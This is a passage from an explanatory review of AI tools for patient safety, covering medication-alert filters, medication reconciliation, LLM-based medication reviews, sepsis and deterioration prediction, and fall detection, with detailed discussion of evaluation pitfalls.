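| Filter hides the alert | 89 | 54,011 | 54,100 |
| Total | 8,902 | 91,098 | 100,000 |

The filter hides about 600 alerts for each one that staff would have acted on. Over the year, it would have hidden about 1.9 million alerts, or roughly 230 for each of the 8,270 staff who received them. It would also have hidden about 3,100 alerts that would have led staff to change a prescription, or eight a day. Staff would still ignore four in five of the remaining alerts.

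Whether this is a good exchange depends on which 3,100 warnings the filter removes. Few people would object if most of them concern two brands of the same mild painkiller, but if 30 concern daily methotrexate, the filter is dangerous even though it meets the 1% limit, which counts both kinds of warning equally. A hospital could exempt the most dangerous combinations from the filter and apply the limit to the rest.

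Doctors and pharmacists know which alerts matter, but the alerts also interrupt them, while patients bear the risk of a hidden warning. That is a reason to have a hospital committee responsible for drug safety set the limit and regularly examine a sample of hidden alerts. Graafsma and colleagues note that committees drawn from several professions have already worked well for choosing which rules to switch off.

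A more basic problem is that the filter learns which alerts are useful from how staff respond to them. If tired doctors habitually dismiss a correct warning about kidney function, the model learns to hide it, and the table above counts the hidden warning as a success. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* makes this objection and describes an alternative that uses facts about the patient instead of staff behaviour. If the record shows that someone with a listed allergy has since taken the drug safely, the program can mark the allergy alert as a probable false alarm.

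One of the two tools in use, at a Korean university hospital, combines a neural network with existing rules to check prescriptions of selected drugs for child outpatients. Monthly alerts fell from 1,613 to 158. In testing, 73% of the tool's alerts were correct, and it found 81% of prescription errors. The other tool is MedAware.

Hospitals can sometimes improve medication alerts without AI. Graafsma and colleagues cite a study in intensive care in which the hospital switched off every drug-interaction alert that experts considered irrelevant there. Doctors then prescribed 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. That study measured prescribing, whereas most of the AI studies report only how many alerts disappeared or how well a model predicted a response.

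### Comparing medication lists

Many errors begin when a patient moves between home, hospital and clinic, because each place keeps its own list of drugs. Medication reconciliation means comparing those lists and correcting unintended differences. Staff build the best possible list of what the patient actually takes, compare it with the current orders, and decide what to do about each difference.

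Suppose the woman with the broken hip takes weekly methotrexate, folic acid and ramipril (a blood-pressure drug) at home. Her hospital orders list daily methotrexate and omit the other two drugs. A program could flag all three differences. The daily methotrexate is an error, and the missing folic acid, which protects against some of methotrexate's side effects, is probably an oversight. The doctor may have stopped the ramipril on purpose because her blood pressure was low after surgery. To distinguish mistakes from deliberate changes, the program would need the reason for each change, which often nobody has written down.

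Research on AI for medication reconciliation has hardly gone beyond building the medication list. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a scoping review with a search up to June 2024, includes 94 studies. All deal with building the list, two also compare lists, and none helps decide what to do about a difference. Only one study tested whether people could use the tool. The review excluded tools that rely entirely on written rules, so its count understates what ordinary software can do. An earlier review found that about half of existing electronic reconciliation tools could already detect differences automatically.

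Of the 94 studies, 67 extract drug information from clinical notes. The program must recognize drug names and doses and also link each dose to the right drug. Of the 72 studies using free text, 28 attempted this linking. Only nine tried to detect recent changes to a drug, such as a new dose or a decision to stop it. Otherwise, a program that processes "stopped warfarin in May" may put warfarin on the list of current medications.

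Another 21 studies used images, mostly photographs of pills. In principle, a program could identify the contents of a pillbox from a patient's photograph. But 10 of the 13 studies that used pill images used images of one pill at a time, and none reported using photographs taken by patients. Eight varied the lighting, background or zoom to imitate ordinary photographs.

Two studies checked whether a pharmacy's medication list was complete using collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. If most patients with a similar set of drugs also take a certain tablet, the program flags it as possibly missing from the list. This is a good reason to ask the patient about the tablet, but weak evidence that they take it.

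Two studies compared medication lists. One checked the drugs in the notes against the discharge prescription and labelled each as "matched" or "discrepant". The other retrieved a list from the record and asked patients to confirm it and add what was missing. The second design can catch drugs that are not in the notes, such as one the patient buys without a prescription.

Better automation might save staff a lot of time, but the benefit to patients is uncertain because the evidence for medication reconciliation is weak. The reviewers cite one systematic review that associated pharmacist-led reconciliation with fewer readmissions, and another that found no significant reduction in health care use. A Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

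### Watching a drug being prepared

A patient can receive the wrong drug even when the order is correct. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist often draws a drug from a vial into a syringe and injects it without a second person checking. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers develop first AI enabled wearable camera to detect drug errors* distinguishes two mistakes. In a vial swap, the clinician fills the syringe from the wrong vial or mislabels the syringe. In a syringe swap, the clinician picks up the wrong syringe, even though it is labelled correctly. Barcode scanning guards against both, but busy staff can forget to scan.

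Chan and colleagues built a camera system that can catch vial swaps before the injection. The clinician wears a small head-mounted camera, and a neural network finds the vial and syringe in the video and classifies their labels. If the labels do not match, the system can warn the clinician. The team trained it on footage of 13 anaesthesia providers in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals, filmed over 55 days.

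A wearable camera system detected vial swaps with 99.6% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity in a test on 418 drug draw-ups, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Detecting clinical medication errors with AI enabled wearable cameras* (2024). Some draw-ups took place in routine care and others in a controlled setting. The test therefore shows that the system can read labels well, but not how often it would prevent a mistake during ordinary surgery.

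Even a specificity of 98.8% may produce mostly false alarms, because vial swaps are rare. If one occurred in every 1,000 draws, then in 10,000 draws the system would catch all or nearly all of the 10 swaps and raise about 120 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. According to *A new set of eyes*, the developers' own account, 5–10% of all drugs are given in error, but that figure includes many mistakes that comparing two labels cannot detect, such as when a doctor orders the wrong drug and the vial and syringe still match.

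A cheaper device is at an earlier stage. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* reports a pilot at CoRSU Rehabilitation Hospital in Uganda, where staff wore the camera during eight surgical sessions and recorded more than 20 hours of video. The camera analysed images on the device, which would suit hospitals with poor internet connections. The team examined battery life, comfort and reliability, but has not yet measured how accurately the system detects errors or how many false alarms it raises.

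### Reviewing the whole record with a language model

A language model can process a patient's full history and assess all the drugs together. For example, it might connect daily methotrexate with a falling blood count and a missing folic acid prescription, whereas older tools would need a separate rule for each.

*A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 studies of generative AI and drug harm published up to October 2024. The preprint, whose search ended eight months earlier, covered only 14. Seven of the 30 concern drug interactions, 12 concern treatment advice, and the rest mostly concern monitoring drugs for side effects. No study tested a model prospectively. The studies of treatment advice used written cases, multiple-choice questions and drug enquiries, which usually contain all the information needed to answer them.

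Results with early chatbots varied widely. In one study, four chatbots classified drug interactions with 47% to 79% accuracy against a standard drug reference. In another, ChatGPT was right about 39 of 40 drug pairs. A third study compared GPT-4 with experts on whether patients should stop taking benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. They agreed in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the criterion, but after correction for chance their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

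The most detailed test on real records is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), which used the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, England. It tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, without the doctors' free-text notes or access to a drug reference or guidelines. It had to list the problems with the patient's drugs and propose a specific action.

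The team chose 300 patients in three groups of 100. The first group met at least one of 10 established indicators of risky prescribing. The second met none but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor. The third also met none, and the model had flagged half of its patients. The team then removed 23 cases with poor data, leaving 277.

One experienced clinician judged every case with the model's answer on screen. The team had hoped to use past medication reviews as the reference standard, but their codes for whether a problem was found were uninformative. Doctors changed the patient's drugs within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

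| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, according to the clinician | 206 |
| – flagged by the model | 206 (100%) |
| – flagged, with all problems correct | 121 (59%) |
| – flagged, with all problems and the action correct | 71 (34%) |
| Had no problem | 71 |
| – left unflagged by the model | 59 (83%) |
| Fully correct answer, all 277 patients | 130 (47%) |

The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but gave a fully correct answer for only a third of them. In 85 cases it was partly right about the problems. In 57 of these it listed both real problems and wrong ones, and in the other 28 it listed only real problems but missed something. In a separate automated comparison with the clinician's judgements, over repeated runs, the model found 57% of the individual problems, and 69% of the problems it listed were real.

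Normand and colleagues sorted the mistakes into five types, with 178 instances in 148 patients.

| Type of failure | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident with uncertain information | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without consulting the specialist, although the patient's serious disease might return |
| Guideline did not suit the patient | 49 | Advised a frail woman of 80 to restart all the heart drugs she had stopped nine months earlier |
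| Misunderstood how care works in practice | 30 | Treated ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Gave false descriptions of a heart drug, Monomil XL, in three cases, once calling it an opioid |
| Unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of these failures were errors of fact, so the team concludes that more medical knowledge would not solve the main problem. However, that share depends on how the failures are classified. The team itself attributes the 30 failures about practice to missing knowledge of how British doctors prescribe, and nine of the 51 cases of overconfidence were failures to notice a risk, such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid. If these 39 failures count as gaps in knowledge, the ratio of reasoning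 failures to knowledge failures drops from about 6:1 to less than 2:1.

Supplying the knowledge may not be enough. The prompt stated that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, but the model still treated such pairs as mistakes. The prompt also included an instruction to consider whether a patient was near the end of life.

Some of the overconfidence probably came from the prompt. The team didn't want a model that always advised seeing a doctor, so the prompt asked for decisive actions and ruled out vague advice and referrals that named no action. The clinician marked the model down for recommending action when it should have gathered information or asked a specialist. A version that could request a missing blood test or look up a drug might do better, and the team recommends trying one.

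The headline figures are also probably too favourable, because the clinician saw the model's answers before judging the cases. When the team ran the model 10 times on each patient, it again flagged 96.4% of those it had first flagged, but again cleared only 62.9% of those it had first cleared. At those rates, a new run would match the clinician's yes-or-no judgement in about 88% of cases, compared with the 95.7% observed. The gap suggests that seeing the model's answers influenced the clinician. A second reviewer who had not seen them would have provided a more reliable standard, but restrictions on data access made it hard to add one.

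An experienced clinician also rated the harm that would result if someone followed each faulty recommendation without checking it. About 48% of the failures would have caused no harm and 44% mild harm. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, which could mean extra treatment or permanent injury. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

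The model did worst with patients on 15 or more drugs, who most need a review. Its average score for them was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for patients on four or fewer. Changing the patient's stated ethnicity made no measurable difference. A smaller version of the model scored lower, as did two Google models, one of which had extra medical training.

The team could not test the largest models available because the secure data system had limited computing power. Today's models are stronger and may make fewer of these mistakes, but the data would still have the same gaps. If a frail patient and her doctor agreed to stop her heart drugs and the record omits this, a better model can at most identify that it needs more information.

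## Predicting deterioration, infection and blood clots

Patients can develop an infection, a blood clot or sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, even after the right drugs and a successful operation. Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff before this happens. The best-tested models rank patients by risk fairly well, but most of their alerts are false. Their published accuracy depends heavily on how researchers define the event and how far ahead of it a warning may come.

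### From measurements to an alert

Wards have long assessed patients' risk of deterioration with scores that a nurse can add up by hand. In the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a breathing rate of 23 a minute earns two points, an oxygen saturation of 94% one point, and an upper blood-pressure reading of 98 two points. A higher total means a greater risk. The score leaves out blood tests, diagnoses and the patient's age.

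Machine-learning models use more of the patient's record and recalculate the risk automatically. One example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the software collects the patient's latest vital signs and test results, along with age, diagnoses, drugs, procedures and nurses' assessments. It runs them through a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before, and produces a score from 0 to 100. Hospitals can adapt the model using data from their own past patients before they start using it.

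Ideally, a model's output is a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of sepsis within six hours, about 10 of them will develop it in that time. The Epic score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital therefore needs its own data to choose a threshold, the score at which the software alerts staff.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis prediction model for five and a half months at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States without showing staff the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Of 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 involved sepsis. At a score threshold of 9, the model would have flagged about 42,000 visits and caught about 4,800 of the sepsis cases (82%) before onset, so only 11% of its flags would have been correct. No more than half of the flags were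 correct at any threshold.

### How the time window changes the results

Wong and colleagues tested the same model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. In each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at some point before onset.

| What counts as a correct warning | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
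| At least one high score before sepsis (one result per visit) | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Each high score, if sepsis follows at any time in the visit | 0.72–0.83 | 19–31% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Each high score, if sepsis follows within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 22–42% | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Each high score, if sepsis follows within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 25–44% | 2–4% | 24–69 |

Every row uses the same model and threshold. The per-visit results look best because a single high score at any time before sepsis counts as a success. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the correct warnings came more than 81 hours before onset, when a nurse checking the patient might well have found nothing wrong.

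The four-hour window has the opposite fault, because it counts a warning five hours ahead as a false alarm even though that would be plenty of time to take blood and start antibiotics. The right window depends on what staff will do with the warning. A hospital that wants a daily watchlist can use the per-visit results, while one that sends a nurse to the bedside after every alert needs the results for a short window.

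Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger gap with the same Epic model. Its AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they assessed every score separately. The positive predictive value was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second.

Researchers must also decide when to assess the patients who never develop sepsis. In the last hours of their stay, these patients are usually well enough to go home, so a model can easily tell them apart from patients about to develop sepsis. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured this effect in a public collection of US intensive-care records. The AUC for a prediction six hours ahead was 0.14 lower when the comparison patients were assessed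 after the same length of time in intensive care as the sepsis patients. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025) acknowledges a similar advantage for the French SEPSI Score, because researchers assessed patients with sepsis at its onset and everyone else at random times.

The bias can also make a model look worse. If an evaluation uses each patient's highest score, patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high score by chance. Correcting for this raised the AUC by 0.08 in Lichtner's data from the Charité hospital in Berlin.

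Lichtner also estimated how often an alarm would sound. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, the Berlin patients without sepsis would each have set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Silencing the system for four hours after each alarm would have cut this to about three a day. Wong and colleagues point out that silencing reduces the number of alarms but does not make them more accurate.

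### What the reviews of sepsis models found

*Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of studies published from January 2015 to June 2025. It covers 37 studies of adults in intensive care, selected from 1,803 unique records. The models predicted sepsis three to 24 hours ahead, with AUCs from about 0.81 to 0.99.

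Most of the studies used old records, and most tested the model on patients from the same source as its training data. Few tested a model at another institution or ran one during actual care. The reviewers do not say how many did either, so the rate of external validation cannot be calculated from their review. They looked for several known causes of bias but did not use a formal tool to assess it.

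The main concern is that many models may detect sepsis that has already begun instead of predicting it. Some studies used the same information to make the prediction and to define the outcome, a problem called information leakage. For example, a common definition of sepsis requires a rise of two points in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. If a model also takes the SOFA score as an input, a patient whose score has just risen by one point is already halfway to meeting the definition. This overlap can produce a very high AUC without giving doctors any useful warning.

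*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 34 studies and obtained an average AUC of 0.913. Its 95% prediction interval is more useful because it gives the range in which a similar model's AUC would probably fall in a new setting. That range is 0.660 to 0.983, or mediocre to nearly perfect. Nine of the studies used the same public data set, MIMIC-III, so the results are not fully independent. Some of the paper's authors work for AITRICS, a Korean company that sells prediction software to hospitals.

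Lee and colleagues found a slightly higher average AUC for sepsis predictions more than four hours ahead (0.926) than for shorter ones (0.894). The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the gap probably reflects differences between the studies' patients and methods rather than sepsis being easier to predict from further away. Lichtner compared time windows using one model and one group of patients at a time, and found that predictions generally improved closer to onset.

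### What counts as sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it by combining signs in the medical record. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same visits using three established definitions: Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research; SEP-1, the basis for quality reporting by US hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, meant for public health surveillance.

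| Definition | What marks the onset | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

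The last two columns use a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest positive predictive value, partly because more patients meet its criteria. A company could truthfully advertise this model with an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94. If two companies reported those figures for different products, a hospital could not tell whether the difference came from the products or from the definitions of sepsis.

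Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis can still end up with different training data. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) compared several ways of applying Sepsis-3 to one collection of intensive-care records. The number of admissions available for training ranged from 737 to 1,861, depending on how the researchers identified the onset of sepsis and how long they allowed for organ function to worsen.

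The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Most of these patients were at low risk, and ranking them below very sick patients raises a model's AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. For warnings within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill. The intensive-care figure is below the whole range in González Garcés and colleagues' review of intensive-care models, although the studies in that review used various definitions and time windows.

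### Models that detect doctors' suspicions

A model can also perform well in testing by picking up on what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once the orders are in the record, the model's risk score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3:00. In testing, this counts as a warning almost three hours ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the model's score rose.

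Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in the first version of the Epic model. That version used antibiotics as an input and has done poorly in several independent tests. Their data covered 77,000 adults at University of Michigan Health, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.62 overall but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the team counted only the scores from before treatment began.

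Removing antibiotics from the inputs does not fully solve the problem. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the fact that a test was done is informative, whatever the result. For each measurement, Lichtner's models had an input indicating whether it was missing. Some newer models also process doctors' notes, which may say that the patient might have an infection.

Version 2 of the Epic model depends much less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline for a warning earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The median correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

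Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell little or not at all when they used only scores from before an order for cultures or antibiotics. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that drop may come from a change in which patients were compared. A measure that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining group.

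Doctors may also want to treat well before the formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. If doctors on a ward acted that early, a warning 3.4 hours before onset would come too late to help them. But a doctor with 20 patients may notice the same signs much later than a clinician who can give a short case description full attention.

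These tests cannot show whether a model finds sepsis that clinicians miss. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized counts as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the researchers record a false alarm, even though that alert could have helped most.

Staff could see the alerts in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, so an alert might have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as a confirmed case. The team found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, so a large effect is unlikely. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues avoids this problem because staff did not see the alerts.

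The 60% sensitivity in the four systems also excludes some of the patients who became ill fastest. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that caught 60% of the other cases there would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

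### General deterioration

Patients also deteriorate from bleeding, heart failure and many other causes, so some models predict the outcome rather than its cause. One of the largest recent validation studies is *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025). The model uses vital signs, laboratory results, demographic data and staff documentation to estimate the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The developers trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals. They then tested it on 1,769,461 past admissions and on new patients in 2023 and 2024, in a validation programme covering 21 hospitals. Few sepsis models have been tested on this scale, and testing on new patients guards against a model that works only on old records.

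Improvement over points scores matters more to a hospital than a model's AUC alone. *MultiCardioNet* (2026) cites a review of six studies in which statistical and machine-learning models had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for points scores. Staff using the models would have had to assess 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with 7.1 using points scores. This would avoid about 220 unnecessary assessments for every 100 deteriorating patients found.

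Transfer to intensive care is a less clear outcome than death because it depends partly on a doctor's judgement, on staffing and on how full the unit is. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) criticizes an earlier children's model, which had an AUC of 0.84, for predicting any transfer to intensive care. If the last intensive-care bed is taken, a child may get the same treatment on the ward, and the data will show no deterioration. A model trained on these data partly learns the hospital's admission habits.

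Using the model can distort the outcome further. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside early and treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the predicted event never happens, and a simple count would record the alert as false. To find out whether warnings prevent harm, researchers need to compare patients treated with and without them.

### Infections acquired in hospital

In the older infection research that Bates and colleagues reviewed, one model predicted bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in a large vein) with an AUC of 0.82. Another program used video to judge whether hospital staff cleaned their hands and was right 75% of the time.

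More recent research covers a wider range of tasks but has many of the same weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* (Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 39 studies, chosen from 628 unique records after a search of six databases for studies published from January 2016 to January 2026. Surgical wound infections were the most common subject, with 16 studies. Most of the researchers developed or tested a model on past records, and none ran a randomized trial.

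One study in the review tested a neural network to detect wound infections after colorectal surgery. Its AUC was 0.963, but only 21.1% of the cases it flagged were infections, or 28.9% when the researchers combined it with written rules. With the network alone, an infection-control team would read about five flagged charts to find each infection, which may be acceptable for surveillance.

Another study used admission records to predict urinary tract infections. A decision tree had a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 64.2%, while a neural network had 57.3% and 81.4%. With both models, more than 99% of the patients who weren't flagged had no infection, mainly because these infections are rare. The tree found more infections than the network but raised more false alarms, so which model is better depends on what staff do when a patient is flagged. If a nurse only asks whether the patient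 still needs a urinary catheter, the extra false alarms do little harm.

Models can also help doctors choose antibiotics, which they often have to prescribe before the laboratory identifies the bacteria and the drugs that kill them. One model in the review used patients' histories to predict resistance in urinary infections, with an AUC of 0.70 for amoxicillin and 0.80 for ciprofloxacin. Its choices would have produced 42% fewer mismatches between drug and bacteria than the doctors' prescriptions did. However, a doctor may avoid the best-matched drug because of an allergy or weak kidneys. Another system gave a recommendation in 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often the recommendation was right.

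Only one study in the review reported fewer infections after staff began using an AI system. Cameras and speakers guided them through handwashing and putting on protective equipment, and the infection rate fell from 1.31% to 0.38%. Mustafa and colleagues caution that the study's design cannot show whether the system caused the fall, since other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

### Blood clots

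A clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, can break loose and block an artery in the lung. Some of the models that Bates and colleagues found predict who will get a clot, and others help decide whether a patient with symptoms needs a scan. One model for hospital patients predicted future clots with an AUC of only 0.69.

A neural network for patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein gave more promising results. It ruled out a clot without an ultrasound scan in 38% of patients, with a false-negative rate of 0.2%. If that rate refers to the patients whom the network cleared, it would miss a clot in about one in 500 of them. A hospital would still need to test the network on its own patients, because a similar model for lung clots became much less accurate on outside data.

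Bates and colleagues also describe a model for predicting clots in people having chemotherapy, which increases their risk. The model had a sensitivity of 89%, compared with 11% for the Khorana score, the recommended points score. These figures alone cannot show which is better, because the review gives no specificity for either and a rule that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%.

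Suppose 60 of 1,000 chemotherapy patients will develop a clot. The model would flag 53 of them and the Khorana score about seven. If, for illustration, the model's specificity were 50% and the score's were 90%, the model would also flag 470 patients who would not develop a clot, and the score would flag 94.

Whether the model's 46 extra correct flags justify 376 more false ones depends on the treatment. Blood thinners prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, so giving them to everyone the model flags could do more harm than good. If the hospital only taught those patients to recognize the symptoms of a clot, the extra false flags would do little harm. If the model's specificity were also 90%, it would clearly be better than the Khorana score. A fair comparison would set both tools to the same specificity, or count the clots prevented and the bleeding caused at the threshold doctors would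 use.

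## Detecting falls, pressure injuries and surgical complications

Sepsis models work mostly from data that staff already record. Patient charts contain much less about how a patient got out of bed, which areas of skin bore their weight for hours, or what a surgeon could see before cutting. Sensors, cameras and surgical video can supply some of that information. Tools that use these sources often perform very well in the laboratory, but few studies have counted falls or injuries on real wards, and the results of those studies are mixed.

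| Task | Signal | Method | Output | Gap between test and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting falls | Patient's record | Risk model | List of patients at high risk | Most flagged patients never fall |
| Detecting falls and bed exits | Camera, radar or pressure mat | Recognize a posture or movement | Alert to a nurse | Tests use staged falls, and help may come too late |
| Preventing pressure injuries | Record, or sensors under the patient | Risk model or pressure map | Risk score or warning | Some models need data that arrive too late |
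| Judging risk before surgery | Patient's record | Risk model | Chance of death or complications | A correct score may not change the outcome |
| Checking an operation | Surgical video | Recognize anatomy, tools and steps | Prompt on the surgeon's screen | Most tests use recorded or experimental footage |

### Predicting who will fall

Predicting a fall gives nurses time to help the patient beforehand, whereas a detector recognizes a fall as it happens and calls for help.

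Bates and colleagues describe a model that predicted inpatient falls from the previous day's data with 65% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose a hospital used it on 10,000 inpatients, of whom 1.1%, or 110, will fall. The model would flag about 72 of the 110, along with 2,967 patients who will not fall, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The share could be even lower, because 1.1% is the rate for a whole hospital stay and the model predicts falls day by day.

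Nurses' checklists, such as the Morse Fall Scale, have a similar weakness. According to *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, they tend to gain sensitivity at the expense of specificity.

Newer models are better at ranking patients by risk, but falls remain hard to predict. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of In-Hospital Falls in Adult Inpatients* (Nishino, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 83,917 patients aged 65 or over at two Japanese hospitals. Of these patients, 2.6% fell within 30 days of admission. The inputs included diagnoses, drugs, blood tests and how much help each patient needed with tasks such as dressing. The best model had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.729 for a simpler statistical model. The table shows what happened to the patients whose records the team set aside for testing.

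| Risk predicted by the best model | Patients | Patients who fell | Share who fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 9,045 | 79 | 0.9% |
| 2% to under 5% | 5,753 | 173 | 3.0% |
| 5% to under 10% | 1,727 | 143 | 8.3% |
| 10% or more | 259 | 40 | 15.4% |

In every group, the share of patients who fell was within the predicted range. But a hospital that gave extra help only to the group with the highest predicted risk could prevent at most 40 of the 435 falls. More than half of the falls happened to patients with a predicted risk below 5%, because there were so many such patients.

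The incident reports may be as useful to a ward as the model. Nearly half of the falls were related to using the toilet, and falls peaked between 4 and 6 a.m. A ward could offer patients help using the toilet during those hours without needing the model.

A model that relies on an admission assessment also misses later changes in a patient's mobility. Kim, Seo and colleagues therefore combined patient records with data from sensors that continuously track patients' locations (*Predicting In‐Hospital Fall Risk Using Machine Learning With Real‐Time Location System*, 2025).

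Even a correct flag helps only if nurses can act on it effectively. *Supported implementation of tailored hospital fall prevention interventions*, the protocol for a ward trial of prevention programmes, notes that few strategies have strong evidence of preventing falls in hospital. The evaluations of prediction tools in De Micco and colleagues' 2025 review are consistent with this. One tool slightly reduced falls at first, but the reduction did not last. Another did not significantly reduce falls, although a third study reported fewer falls than in a control group.

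### Why staged falls prove little

Fall detectors use cameras, wearable sensors, radar or smart carpets. A typical camera system locates the patient's joints in each frame, builds a stick figure from them, and classifies its posture and movement. Bates and colleagues found reported accuracies of up to 100%, but these came from experiments and training data.

In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that accuracy remains outside the laboratory. They trained the same type of video model on each of several public collections of staged falls, then tested each model on other videos from the same collection and on videos of genuine accidents. They scored the models separately on recognizing a fall and on recognizing a person who had already fallen. The table gives F1 scores for three of the collections.

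| Training videos | Fall, staged | Fall, genuine | Person on the floor, staged | Person on the floor, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| CMDFall | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| UP-Fall | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Staged videos show healthy actors falling in a few tidy rooms. The actors usually get up at once, so the videos include few examples of someone lying helpless on the floor. That case matters more to a hospital, because a long time on the floor raises the risk of death. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) reports that a video-processing language model classified several staged falls as deliberate because the performers got up within seconds. Older people's real falls are slower and more varied, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms.

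Splitting video clips at random can also inflate a score, because the same actor may appear in both the training and the test set. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) therefore adds separate tests on people the model has not seen and on bodies partly hidden from the camera. On a ward, a blanket or a bed rail often hides part of the patient.

The genuine accidents are also an imperfect test for hospitals. Many happened outdoors, and few resemble an 80-year-old sliding off a mattress, so the scores in the table do not predict performance on a ward. They do show that a detector can score perfectly on staged falls and still miss about four in ten real ones, as happened with Le2i.

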